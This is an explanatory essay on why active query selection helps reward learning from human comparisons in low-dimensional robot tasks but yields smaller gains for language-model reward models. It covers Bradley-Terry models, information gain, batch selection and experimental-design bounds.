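# Why active reward learning gains in low-dimensional robotics shrink for language-model reward models

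## Learning a reward from comparisons and choosing which to ask

Reward learning from comparisons teaches a machine what a person wants without requiring anyone to write the objective as a formula. The person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, such as two paths of a robot arm or two summaries of the same article. Each answer is a label, and an algorithm uses a set of labels to fit a reward model, a function that scores any path or text. A planner or training procedure then searches for behaviour that scores highly. Collecting human answers takes time and money, so researchers have developed active selection, in which the algorithm estimates which comparisons would teach it most and asks the person only about those, instead of drawing comparisons at random.

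How much it helps to choose the questions varies a great deal with the setting. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) worked with a Fetch robot, an arm on a mobile base, that had to reach for an object past an obstacle. In simulation, they described each path by four numbers: how close the gripper came to the object, to the table and to the obstacle, and how fast it moved on average. In the study with real people, they dropped speed, and each participant answered 30 questions. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so learning what a user wants means finding three or four weights. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, describe hand-coded features with learned weights as the typical design in this field. Choosing the questions helps in such problems. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*,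 Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) found in a driving simulation that their active method approached the desired reward faster than non-active ones.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, learned a reward for summaries of Reddit posts without a list of features to weigh. They took a language model that they had already trained to write summaries, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the result to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. Their models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and the dataset they released holds 64,832 comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Halving the number of labels would therefore save far more work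 here than on the robot arm. Active selection seems to work when labels are few and easy to collect, but when Gleave and Irving tried it on summaries, it did no better than choosing comparisons at random.

### From answers to a reward model

Both cases rest on one assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers item A to item B as

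P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. People therefore make mistakes under this model, and they make most of them when the two items are close in value.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the constant by shifting the scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. For a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference in reward between paths A and B equals the weights multiplied by the feature difference (the features of A minus those of B). A label can therefore give information about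 the weights only through this feature difference. If two paths differ only in speed, the label gives information only about the weight on speed.

Fitting a reward model means finding the function r that makes the observed choices most probable, which is done by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all labels. If the current model gave probability p to the choice the person made, the gradient from that label raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's in proportion to 1 − p. A choice the model had predicted with probability 0.95 therefore changes the scores very little, while one it had given probability 0.1 changes them a lot. Active selection can help because some labels change the fit far more than others.

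Such a fit produces one best function and doesn't record how many others would have explained the answers nearly as well. With only a few weights, an algorithm can keep that record. Bıyık and colleagues maintain a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible weight vectors given the answers so far. After each answer, they multiply each weight vector's probability by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescale. In a simple example, there are only two possible kinds of user, equally likely at the start. One cares mostly about avoiding obstacles and would choose a wide detour over a fast direct path with probability 0.9. The other cares mostly about speed and would choose the detour with probability 0.2. If the person picks the detour, the probability that they are the cautious kind rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

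Nobody can do this Bayesian updating exactly for billions of parameters. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that such methods may not suit complex domains because of the computation they require and the strong assumptions they make about the reward. The usual substitute is an ensemble of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the labels. Where the models disagree, the labels presumably don't determine the reward.

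### Choosing the next comparison

Active selection runs in a loop. The algorithm fits a reward model to the labels collected so far, or updates its posterior with them. It then uses an acquisition function to score each comparison in the candidate pool, the set it may choose from. It asks the person about the comparison with the highest score, adds the answer to the data, and repeats.

Bıyık and colleagues used a pool of 500,000 comparisons generated in advance from random movements of the robot. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead sample sixteen responses from the language model for each prompt and label one of the 120 possible pairs. In both settings, the algorithm looks only for the best next question, because finding the best whole series is computationally intractable in general. Refitting a large model after every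 label would take too much compute, so Asghari and colleagues collect answers to 64 prompts at a time. However, larger batches can include several comparisons that provide nearly the same information.

The natural quantity for the score to measure is uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) divides into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If every earlier comparison showed the arm passing beside the obstacle and a new one shows it passing over the top, the existing labels are little help in predicting which path the user would prefer, but a few answers would settle it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves. If people split evenly between a short summary that leaves out a detail and a longer, complete one, collecting more answers doesn't make the next one easier to predict.

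Summaries have plenty of the second kind. Stiennon and colleagues call the tradeoff between length and coverage an arbitrary decision, and the researchers on their team agreed with one another on only 73% of the comparisons they checked. Some of that disagreement must reflect stable differences in taste, which are not strictly chance but have much the same effect on a reward model that gives each summary one score for everybody.

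A single reward model's prediction does not distinguish the two. A predicted probability of 0.5 may mean that the training data contained no pairs like this one, or that it contained many and people disagreed about them. Comparing predictions from several models can separate these cases, as the example of the two imaginary users shows. The table gives the probability that each user would prefer the first path to the second, and what we would learn from an answer about which user gave it.

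| Paths to compare | Cautious user | Hurried user | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour or fast direct path | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 bits |
| Reaching the object or stopping short | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Two nearly identical paths | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Most of the literature uses one of a few rules for choosing:

- Random selection draws comparisons uniformly from the pool and ignores their content.
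- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted probability lies closest to 0.5.
- Disagreement takes the comparison on which the members of an ensemble, or samples from the posterior, differ most in their predictions, usually by variance.
- Information gain takes the comparison whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about the reward model, measured in bits and averaged over the possible answers.
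- Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random from the posterior or the ensemble and selects the item that this model scores highest.

In the table, uncertainty sampling picks the two nearly identical paths because 0.50 is closer to even than 0.55, but the answer provides no information. Disagreement and information gain both pick the detour. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed in the same way on summaries, where aleatoric uncertainty varies widely between comparisons and is often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. But disagreement and information gain depend on the spread of the models being right. If the ensemble had contained two cautious users and no hurried one, the detour would have seemed as uninformative as the other two questions.

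Some methods called "active" follow none of these rules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a language model on preferences between its own fresh responses without a separate reward model. The active method first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are most uncertain, and then, among those, the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these are the pairs whose preference labels are easiest to predict. An unexpected label would be very informative, but the model gives such labels a low probability. Oh and colleagues report that this method did not beat random selection, but the result is therefore only weak evidence against selecting by disagreement or information gain.

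### The gain, and two ways to lose it

The gain from active selection is the number of labels needed under random selection divided by the number needed under active selection to reach the same result. If random selection needs 400 labels to reach a certain accuracy and active selection needs 100, the gain is 4. A gain of 1 means that active selection saved no labels.

The "same result" in this definition may be the agreement between learned and true weights, as in the robot simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, or the share of prompts on which a trained language model beats an earlier version. The ratio can also change along the learning curve, so a gain means little without a stated target. The baseline must differ from the active method only in how it selects comparisons. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what another procedure reached with 200,000, but that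 procedure collects all its labels on responses from the initial language model and trains afterwards. Their tenfold figure is not a gain in this sense because it combines active selection with several other improvements. The ratio also excludes computing time. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, a cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the active method as with random selection.

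The gain is the number of labels random selection needs divided by the number active selection needs, so a change in either number can shrink it. In the earlier example, random selection needed 400 labels and active selection needed 100, a gain of 4. If poor uncertainty estimates lead the algorithm to the wrong comparisons, active selection might need 320 labels, and the gain falls to 1.25. The gain also falls to 1.25 if active selection still needs 100 labels but random comparisons become so informative that 125 suffice. Better uncertainty estimates could recover most of the loss in the first case. In the second case they could recover almost nothing, and the smaller gain is no cause for concern because random selection now needs far fewer labels. Reporting only the ratio, or only that two learning curves overlap, leaves unclear which of these happened.

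Random selection was already a competitive baseline before reward learning was applied to language models. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based scores often beat it in experiments, but that it has been competitive in some, and that nobody yet knows which acquisition function to prefer in which domain.

There are four possible explanations for the small gains with language models. The uncertainty estimates may be unreliable. Pretraining may produce representations so good that a random sample of comparisons is enough. The candidate answers may be too similar for the choice among them to matter much. The labels may also be so noisy that even a well-chosen comparison provides little information.

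## The robot case: hand-designed features and a posterior that can be computed

Robots with hand-designed features give active selection close to ideal conditions. The reward depends on only a few weights, so an algorithm can compute which weights remain plausible after each answer. It can also simulate the robot to construct almost any comparison it needs. In most of the experiments, a program answers in place of a person, and often it never makes a mistake.

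### A prior over weights, cut by each answer

A trajectory ξ is the whole sequence of a robot's states and actions over a fixed period. Hand-written formulas reduce it to a short vector of features Φ(ξ), and the reward is

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

where d is the number of features. The formulas can be as complicated as the designer likes. In the driving simulation that Bıyık and colleagues used in 2019, one feature averages exp(−30x²) over the drive, where x is the distance from the car to the nearest lane centre. It equals 1 for a car that never leaves the centre and drops quickly as the car drifts. Only the weights are unknown.

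A person who never errs prefers A exactly when w · ψ is positive, where ψ is the feature difference Φ(A) − Φ(B). The weight vectors with w · ψ = 0 form a flat surface through the origin at right angles to ψ (a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three). Each label places w on one side of this surface and rules out the weight vectors on the other side. Doubling every weight changes none of this person's answers, so the answers reveal only the direction of w. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, starts from a uniform distribution over the ball of radius 1, which favours no direction.

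Real people do err, so a practical method lowers the probability of weight vectors that disagree with an answer instead of deleting them. The logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model would do this, but Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, replace it with a simpler factor that speeds up the computation. If the person chose A, they multiply the probability of each w by

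min(1, exp(w · ψ))

A weight vector keeps its full probability if it agrees with the answer, 37% of it if it disagrees by a reward difference of 1, and 5% if it disagrees by 3.

After n answers, the posterior is proportional to the prior times n such factors, and no simple formula gives averages over it. Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates these averages by drawing samples, which requires the posterior only up to a constant. The Metropolis algorithm, a standard version, starts at some weight vector and proposes a small random step. If the posterior is higher at the new point, the algorithm moves there. If it is lower, the algorithm moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior value to the old one, in which the unknown constant cancels, and otherwise stays where it is. Over many steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

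Bıyık and Sadigh keep 1,000 samples, so any average over the posterior becomes an average over 1,000 vectors of three to six numbers each. The logarithm of each factor is also concave in w, so the posterior has a single peak and the chain can't get stuck on a minor one.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose the comparison that removes the most volume, where "volume" means the total probability left before rescaling. If the person picks A, each weight vector keeps the fraction P(A | w) of its probability, so the share removed is 1 minus the average of P(A | w). The algorithm looks for the pair that guarantees the largest removal whichever answer comes back:

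maximize over A and B: min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

Here E is the average over the samples. If the answers contain no errors, the best possible value is 1/2, which a pair reaches when its cut divides the samples in half.

The search has to run over movements, not directly over feature differences, because the robot's physics makes many of those differences impossible. It optimizes the starting state and the two sequences of actions. In the driving task of Bıyık and colleagues, each trajectory has five steering inputs and five acceleration inputs, so a pair has 20 numbers to optimize besides the starting state. A quasi-Newton method, which follows the gradient of the objective and estimates its curvature, adjusts these numbers until no small change improves the result. The car could drive both trajectories in any resulting pair, but the pair may be only a local optimum.

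Bıyık and colleagues found that comparing a trajectory with itself maximizes the volume removal objective, even though the answer reveals nothing about the user's preferences. If A and B are the same trajectory, the logistic model gives each option a probability of 0.5 under every weight vector, so either answer removes exactly half of the volume, and no pair can guarantee more. In the earlier example of the cautious and hurried users, the detour question guarantees a removal of only 0.45, compared with 0.50 for two identical paths. With two options, the score depends only on the average prediction, so volume removal ranks comparisons exactly as uncertainty sampling does and can likewise prefer an uninformative question to an informative one.

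Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer, which tends to stop at a local optimum before it reaches the uninformative question that compares two identical trajectories. The flaw also depends on the formula for choice probabilities. With the simpler factor min(1, exp(w · ψ)), comparing identical trajectories leaves every probability unchanged, so it removes no volume.

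Pairs that differ can still be nearly impossible to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely at the start. A perfect judge choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would eliminate half of the possibilities with one answer, but a person watching the two movements couldn't tell them apart.

### Information gain

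Bıyık and colleagues instead maximize information gain. If q is the person's answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the objective is

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

This quantity is symmetric in w and q, so it also equals

I(w; q) = H(q) − E[H(q | w)]

which is much easier to compute, because q has only two possible values. The term H(q) measures how unsure the algorithm is about the answer. The term E[H(q | w)] measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights that person might have. A good question has a large H(q) and a small E[H(q | w)]. For the detour and the direct path, the two terms are 0.993 and 0.595 bits, which leaves the 0.40 bits given earlier.

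With M samples w₁, …, w_M from the posterior, the objective becomes

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_i P(q | w_i) · log₂[ P(q | w_i) / P̄(q) ]

where P̄(q) is the average of P(q | w_i) over the samples. The algorithm needs nothing except the predicted probability of each answer under each sample, so the cost is of the same order as for volume removal.

The formula avoids hard questions without a separate term for difficulty. Suppose half of the samples give trajectory A a reward 0.2 higher than B, and the other half give it a reward 0.2 lower. The predicted probabilities of preferring A are then 0.55 and 0.45, and the information gain is only 0.007 bits. If the differences are +3 and −3 instead, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the gain is 0.72 bits. Volume removal scores both questions the same because the average prediction is 0.5 in each case, even though the second yields about a hundred times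 as much information. In the speed example, if the person prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 3 and 7 m/s would divide the range at the same point as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, but would be far easier to answer.

Bıyık and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks: driving, reaching with the Fetch arm, tossing an object into a basket, and an abstract linear system. Fifteen people then answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 did so with a real Fetch robot. Half of each person's questions came from each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task, and in driving and tossing they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. However, these experiments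 compare two active rules. Random selection appears only in a count of wrong answers by simulated users, where information gain did slightly better.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, their greedy method, which chooses one question at a time, gathers at least a share 1 − ε of the information in the best possible series after ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 95% of that information, the method may need three times as many questions. The bound does not show how the method compares with random selection. They also derive a stopping rule for when each question carries a penalty measured in the same units as information. The algorithm should stop as soon as no available question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. Waiting for a better question would not help, because earlier answers can only make later questions less informative on average.

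### Why halving beats random cuts: two weights on a circle

The case with two features and an error-free person can be solved by hand. Only the direction of w matters, so the unknown is a point that could initially be anywhere on a circle. Each comparison corresponds to a line through the centre, and the answer shows which side the point is on. An active method can always choose a comparison whose line bisects the remaining arc. After n labels, the arc is 360/2ⁿ degrees long, which is 0.7 degrees after nine labels. Each answer provides one bit, the most that a choice between two options can give.

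Random selection draws the lines at random angles. Each line meets the circle at two opposite points, so rotating it by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged, and we can place all the lines on a loop of 180 degrees. The user's direction and the n random lines make n + 1 random points on this loop, and the gaps between neighbouring points average 180/(n + 1) degrees. The remaining arc consists of the two gaps next to the user's direction, so its average length is 360/(n + 1) degrees. Random selection needs 511 labels to bring this average down to 0.7 degrees.

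| Remaining arc | Labels with halving | Labels with random cuts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 11.25° | 5 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 2.8° | 7 | 127 | 18 |
| 0.7° | 9 | 511 | 57 |

Random selection falls behind because the earlier labels already determine the answers to most of its questions. A random line passes through a remaining arc of 0.7 degrees with a probability of 0.7/180, or about one in 256. The other lines miss the arc and add no information. At the start, the arc is wide and most random lines cut it, so the advantage of choosing is small. The gain therefore grows without limit as the target becomes more precise, and it should be modest in a study that stops at a rough estimate of the weights. The example assumes perfect answers, and errors put a limit on the gain.

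### The driving experiments

Sadigh tested volume removal on a simulated car with five features: staying on the road, staying in the lane, keeping speed, keeping the heading, and avoiding collisions. An ideal user, a program that knew the true weights, answered 200 comparisons. She measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, averaged over the posterior. Alignment starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the posterior concentrates around the true weights.

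The active method reached significantly higher alignment than the non-active one, with a paired t-statistic of 122 on 1,999 degrees of freedom, so the average difference was about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the differences. This effect is large, but it does not measure how many labels the active method saved. The test used 2,000 pairs, ten times the 200 labels in a run, so the pairs are probably successive points on the same learning curves rather than independent trials. That would make the p-value too small, though it would hardly change which method came out ahead.

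Sadigh also found that constructing questions by optimizing trajectories beat choosing them from a fixed set, by about 0.8 standard deviations on the same calculation. She then removed the car's dynamics and let the algorithm choose any feature difference directly. Active selection still helped, but optimization no longer beat the fixed set, because a fixed set can cover five dimensions fairly well and a search through it can't get stuck at a local optimum. The trajectory optimizer is therefore a way to reach useful feature differences, and a large enough fixed set can replace it.

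In a further study, each person answered ten questions, and the method started from a prior that already described reasonable driving. Each person then rated three drives. The planner had optimized one for the learned weights, one for slightly altered weights and one for strongly altered weights. People tended to prefer the drive from the learned weights, but those weights were very similar for most of them, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator. The study had no random baseline because it was meant to test whether people could use the method.

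### Asking in batches

In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, constructing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. To speed this up, they generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance, computed each pair's feature difference once, and selected ten questions at a time from this pool. This took four to six seconds per question.

Taking the ten highest-scoring questions works poorly because many of them are near copies of one another. On the circle, ten lines through almost the same point are little more informative than one. Finding the exact best batch is infeasible because even a shortlist of 200 questions has about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten. Bıyık and Sadigh tried several shortcuts that spread the questions out. One groups the shortlist into ten clusters by feature difference and takes the most central question of each. A variant first discards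 every question that isn't on the outer boundary of the shortlist. Successive elimination repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar questions until ten remain. In the linear system, where the simulated user made errors, the batch methods learned faster than random selection but more slowly than choosing one question at a time, and successive elimination did best among the batch methods.

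*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) replaced volume removal with information gain and added a method that accounts for both informativeness and variety. The method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that gives higher probability to sets with dissimilar members. Let g_i be the information gain of question i, and let S_ij be the similarity of questions i and j, which is 1 if their feature differences are equal and falls towards 0 as the distance between those differences grows. In the simplest form, the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the matrix with entries g_i · S_ij · g_j. For two questions with a gain of 1 each, the determinant is 1 − S². A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99, so the varied pair is about five times as probable. The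 algorithm builds a batch one question at a time, each time adding the question that gives the largest determinant.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 random reward functions and a user who never made mistakes. The table lists the tasks and the average time the algorithm took to construct each question when generating them one at a time.

| Task | Features | Labels | Seconds per single question |
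|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm | average and final distance to the target, distance to the table, distance to the obstacle | 60 | too slow to run |
| Driving | distance to the lane, speed, heading, distance to the other car | 60 | 36 |
| Tosser | range, altitude, rotation, final distance to the basket | 60 | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | final angle, final distance to the pad, rotation, path length, final vertical speed, duration | 90 | 69 |
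| Swimmer | horizontal displacement, vertical displacement, distance travelled | 60 | 146 |

All the batch methods took less than four seconds per question. Long waits bother the people who answer. Biyik and colleagues recall that participants in the user study of *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) raised concerns about the speed of that system, which also constructed its questions by optimization. The determinantal method learned fastest in every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination was fastest. Taking the ten best questions came last overall. Over the first four minutes of learning, the determinantal method was clearly ahead of both random selection and single questions. Biyik and colleagues think random selection did poorly because its questions were redundant, as on the circle.

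Asking one question at a time also performed badly per label on Lunar Lander and Tosser, as it had in 2018. The single-question method searched the continuous space of actions and apparently stopped at poor local optima, while the batch methods searched the pool of 500,000. On these two tasks, the difference in search quality outweighed the advantage of using each answer before choosing the next question.

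The two batch studies report their advantage over random selection as learning curves, not as a ratio of labels. Together with Sadigh's t-statistics, the curves are good evidence that active selection helps in this setting, but much weaker evidence about how many labels it saves. The random baseline also draws from pairs that the researchers generated with random actions. If many of those pairs show nearly the same movement, some of the gain comes from avoiding redundant pairs, and a more varied pool would narrow the gap.

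Evidence from people is more limited because nobody in the 2018 study answered random questions for comparison, so it can't show how many labels the selection saved. Ten users each answered 150 questions for the driving task and 150 for the tosser, all chosen by successive elimination with volume removal. The researchers judged that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 for tossing. The method picked up real differences between users. One driver preferred collisions to leaving the road, and users disagreed about which basket the tosser should aim for. The 2024 paper reports the same user study.

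### Gaussian processes: rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can express only some preferences. One of the driving features in the 2019 experiments is the squared difference between the car's speed and 1, a target the designers fixed. The weight on this feature determines how much a deviation from that target matters, so no weight can represent a user whose favourite speed is 0.7, even with more labels.

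Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) address this rigidity in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. They note that methods which assume less structure usually need enormous amounts of data, and propose a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as an alternative. Instead of using weights, the designer specifies how strongly the rewards of two trajectories should be correlated, depending on how similar their features are. The reward can then rise towards a favourite speed and fall beyond it, and the algorithm can find that speed from the answers.

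The method still has a posterior, though only an approximate one when the data are comparisons, and the information-gain formula still applies because it requires only predicted probabilities. However, each label can affect a narrower range of predictions. In a linear model, a label about two slow drives also changes the predicted reward of fast ones, since the same weights apply to both. In a Gaussian process with a short correlation range, it mostly changes the predictions for similar drives. The algorithm then needs labels from each region separately, and the number of regions grows quickly with the number of features, which a designer still has to supply. Refitting also takes more computation than for a linear model, which Biyik and colleagues (2024) give as another reason to query in batches.

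### What the setting grants in advance

The experiments assume that the designer has chosen the right features. In simulation, the researchers draw the true weights and have the program answer using the same features as the algorithm, so the model can always represent the true reward. Alignment can then approach 1, and the simulations can never reveal a failure caused by a missing feature. Such failures can occur with real people. If a driver cares about smooth braking and no feature measures it, the algorithm will still become confident about its weights and choose later questions based on that confidence.

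Because there are few weights, 1,000 samples can approximate the posterior, and the spread of their predictions reliably measures the uncertainty that remains after labeling. The small number of weights also keeps the amount to be learned in proportion to the information in the answers, which provide at most one bit each. Even for robots, Palan and colleagues call learning from comparisons very inefficient, because it tries to recover a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers. They therefore start with demonstrations of the task, which leaves less to learn from the comparisons.

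Freedom to construct comparisons matters as much as either of these. Each halving of the circle requires a pair whose line crosses the middle of the remaining arc, however short that arc has become. A simulator can supply such a pair, or a pool of 500,000 pairs can come close, because three to six dimensions are few enough to cover. With a pool of only 20 pairs, the halving would soon stop because none of their lines would still cross the arc. Biyik and colleagues point out that even comparisons between poor trajectories are enough to learn the true reward, as long as their features cover the space well. Comparing two clumsy tosses helps to score a perfect one only because the same four weights apply to all three.

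## What limits the gain from choosing queries

In the circle example, the gain from active selection grows without limit because the person never makes a mistake and the algorithm can query any line. Real people make mistakes, and a pool of sampled texts contains only certain comparisons, so the gain depends on how much more informative the best available labels are than average ones. For a linear reward model, statisticians can measure this information exactly.

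### The information in one comparison

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, choosing A with probability p = σ(w · ψ). Let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is (y − p)ψ. At the true weights this gradient averages zero, and its covariance is the Fisher information of the comparison:

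I = p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

Here ψψᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in the feature difference ψ. The information from separate labels adds up. With enough labels, the covariance of the fitted weights around the true ones is close to the inverse of the total information. For a single weight, the variance is about 1 divided by that total.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a good comparison needs both factors to be large. The factor p(1 − p) is the randomness of the answer, which peaks at 0.25 for an even choice and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. The factor ψψᵀ grows with the square of the feature difference. Nearly identical paths, which can mislead uncertainty sampling, have the largest possible p(1 − p) but almost no feature difference. Shen and colleagues also use the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the players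 differ enormously but p(1 − p) is small because the winner is predictable.

A larger feature difference can make an answer more informative, but it also makes the answer more predictable, so the best query isn't always the one where the person is equally likely to pick either item. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is ψ²p(1 − p), where ψ is the feature difference and p is the probability that the person picks the better item. It peaks when ψ is about 2.4 and p is 92%.

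Optimal experimental design is the study of how to choose labels that make the total information large. With several weights, the total information is a matrix, and its size can be measured in several ways. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the weights plausibly lie. A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the variances of the weights, and G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance among the predictions. If the posterior is roughly normal, D-optimal design is equivalent to maximizing information gain, the rule that worked well on the robots.

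All of these designs depend on p, which in turn depends on the unknown weights. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) solves this problem in two stages. The algorithm labels a small random sample and fits rough weights, then uses them to compute how often to label each item in the pool and collects the remaining labels in those proportions. The paper proves that this single round of adaptation matches the best achievable rate, apart from terms that become negligible as labels accumulate, provided the model is correct and the first sample is large enough. On the circle, by contrast, the algorithm had to choose a new line after every answer. When answers are noisy, most of the benefit comes from labelling the right mixture of comparisons, and reacting to each answer adds little.

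### Lopsided and even pools

A made-up pool shows how much the mixture can matter. Suppose items have two features, and the two items in a pair differ by one unit in feature 1 only in 95% of pairs and in feature 2 only in the other 5%. Both weights are small, so every choice is nearly even, and each label's information about the weight of the feature that differs is roughly 0.25.

Of 100 random labels, about five concern feature 2. Their total information is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the variance of the second weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An algorithm that splits its labels evenly collects 50 on each feature, which reduces this variance to 0.08. Random selection would need 1,000 labels to do as well, so the gain for the second weight is a factor of 10. The even split also raises the variance of the first weight from 0.04 to 0.08. It is the best split under the D-, A- and G-optimality criteria.

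The gain is much smaller if the aim is to predict answers to typical pairs from the same pool. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the excess prediction error, measured by the log-likelihood and averaged over the pool, is essentially

Tr(I_Γ⁻¹ I_U) / m

where m is the number of labels, I_Γ is the average information of the pairs selected for labelling, I_U is the average over the whole pool, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For random selection the two matrices are equal, so the error is d/m with d weights, or 2/m here. For the even split, it is (0.95/0.5 + 0.05/0.5)/m, which is also 2/m. The large improvement on the rare feature exactly cancels the small loss on the common one, because the common feature matters in 19 times as many pairs. The best mixture for this purpose puts 81% of the labels on feature 1 and 19% on feature 2. Its error is 1.44/m, a gain of only 1.39.

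Which of these figures matters depends on how the reward model is used. A test on held-out pairs from the same pool would show almost none of the improvement in the second weight. But a planner or training procedure searches for high-reward behaviour and can reach behaviour in which the rare feature varies a great deal. An error in that feature's weight could then be serious. An active method might therefore barely improve test accuracy and still produce a reward model that is safer to optimize.

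If half of the pairs concern each feature, random selection already produces the even split, and the gain is 1 by every criterion above. The gain is still 1 with more features if the pairs are divided evenly among them. With 1,000 features, each responsible for one pair in a thousand, the error is 1,000/m for both methods, so both need 500 times as many labels as with two features to reach the same error. An even pool doesn't have the redundancy that made random selection inefficient in the robot experiments.

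### Noise near the boundary

Even in a pool that favours no feature, labels differ in how predictable they are. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes how decisive the answers are but leaves the order of the items unchanged. A reward model therefore puts items in the wrong order only when its weights point in the wrong direction, and the useful information is about the components of the weights at right angles to the true vector. If the pool has many dimensions and no favoured direction, feature differences have about the same length at right angles to the weights whether the reward gap is large or small. Labels then differ in value only through p(1 − p). The best ones are nearly even and have a value of 0.25, while random ones have the average value, so the largest possible gain is

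best gain = 0.25 / average of p(1 − p)

*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) derives this ratio for logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear Bradley-Terry model. The active method first fits a rough model to labels for randomly chosen points, then mostly labels the points whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Uncertainty sampling works here because the pool has no near-duplicates and the only noise is the randomness of the logistic model.

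Suppose that reward gaps in the pool follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Computing the average numerically then gives the following limits on the ratio.

| Spread of reward gaps, s | Answers that match the true order | Average p(1 − p) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.151 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.075 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.039 | 6.4 |

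When s is 1, a perfect selector that knows the true weights saves about one label in six. A larger pool wouldn't help, because suitable pairs are already common. When s is 2, about 16% of random pairs have a p between 0.4 and 0.6, and each of these has at least 96% of the maximum value. When s is 10, only 3% of pairs fall in that range, so searching for them helps more.

The limit can also be estimated from how often people agree. If two people each prefer the first option with probability p, independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). An agreement rate a therefore implies an average p(1 − p) of (1 − a)/2, and the largest gain is 0.5/(1 − a). The researchers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 73% of the time. Under these assumptions, the largest gain is 1.85, so the best possible selection would reduce the number of labels needed by 46%.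 A gain of 5 would require 90% agreement. The calculation treats all disagreement as chance variation around one shared reward. It also assumes that the pool has no rare but important features, which could raise the gain.

Noisy answers limit the gain from choosing queries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs that distinguish between two similar weight vectors have nearly equal rewards, so people answer them almost at random. Each further improvement in precision then takes many labels, instead of one as in the circle example, where every answer was correct.

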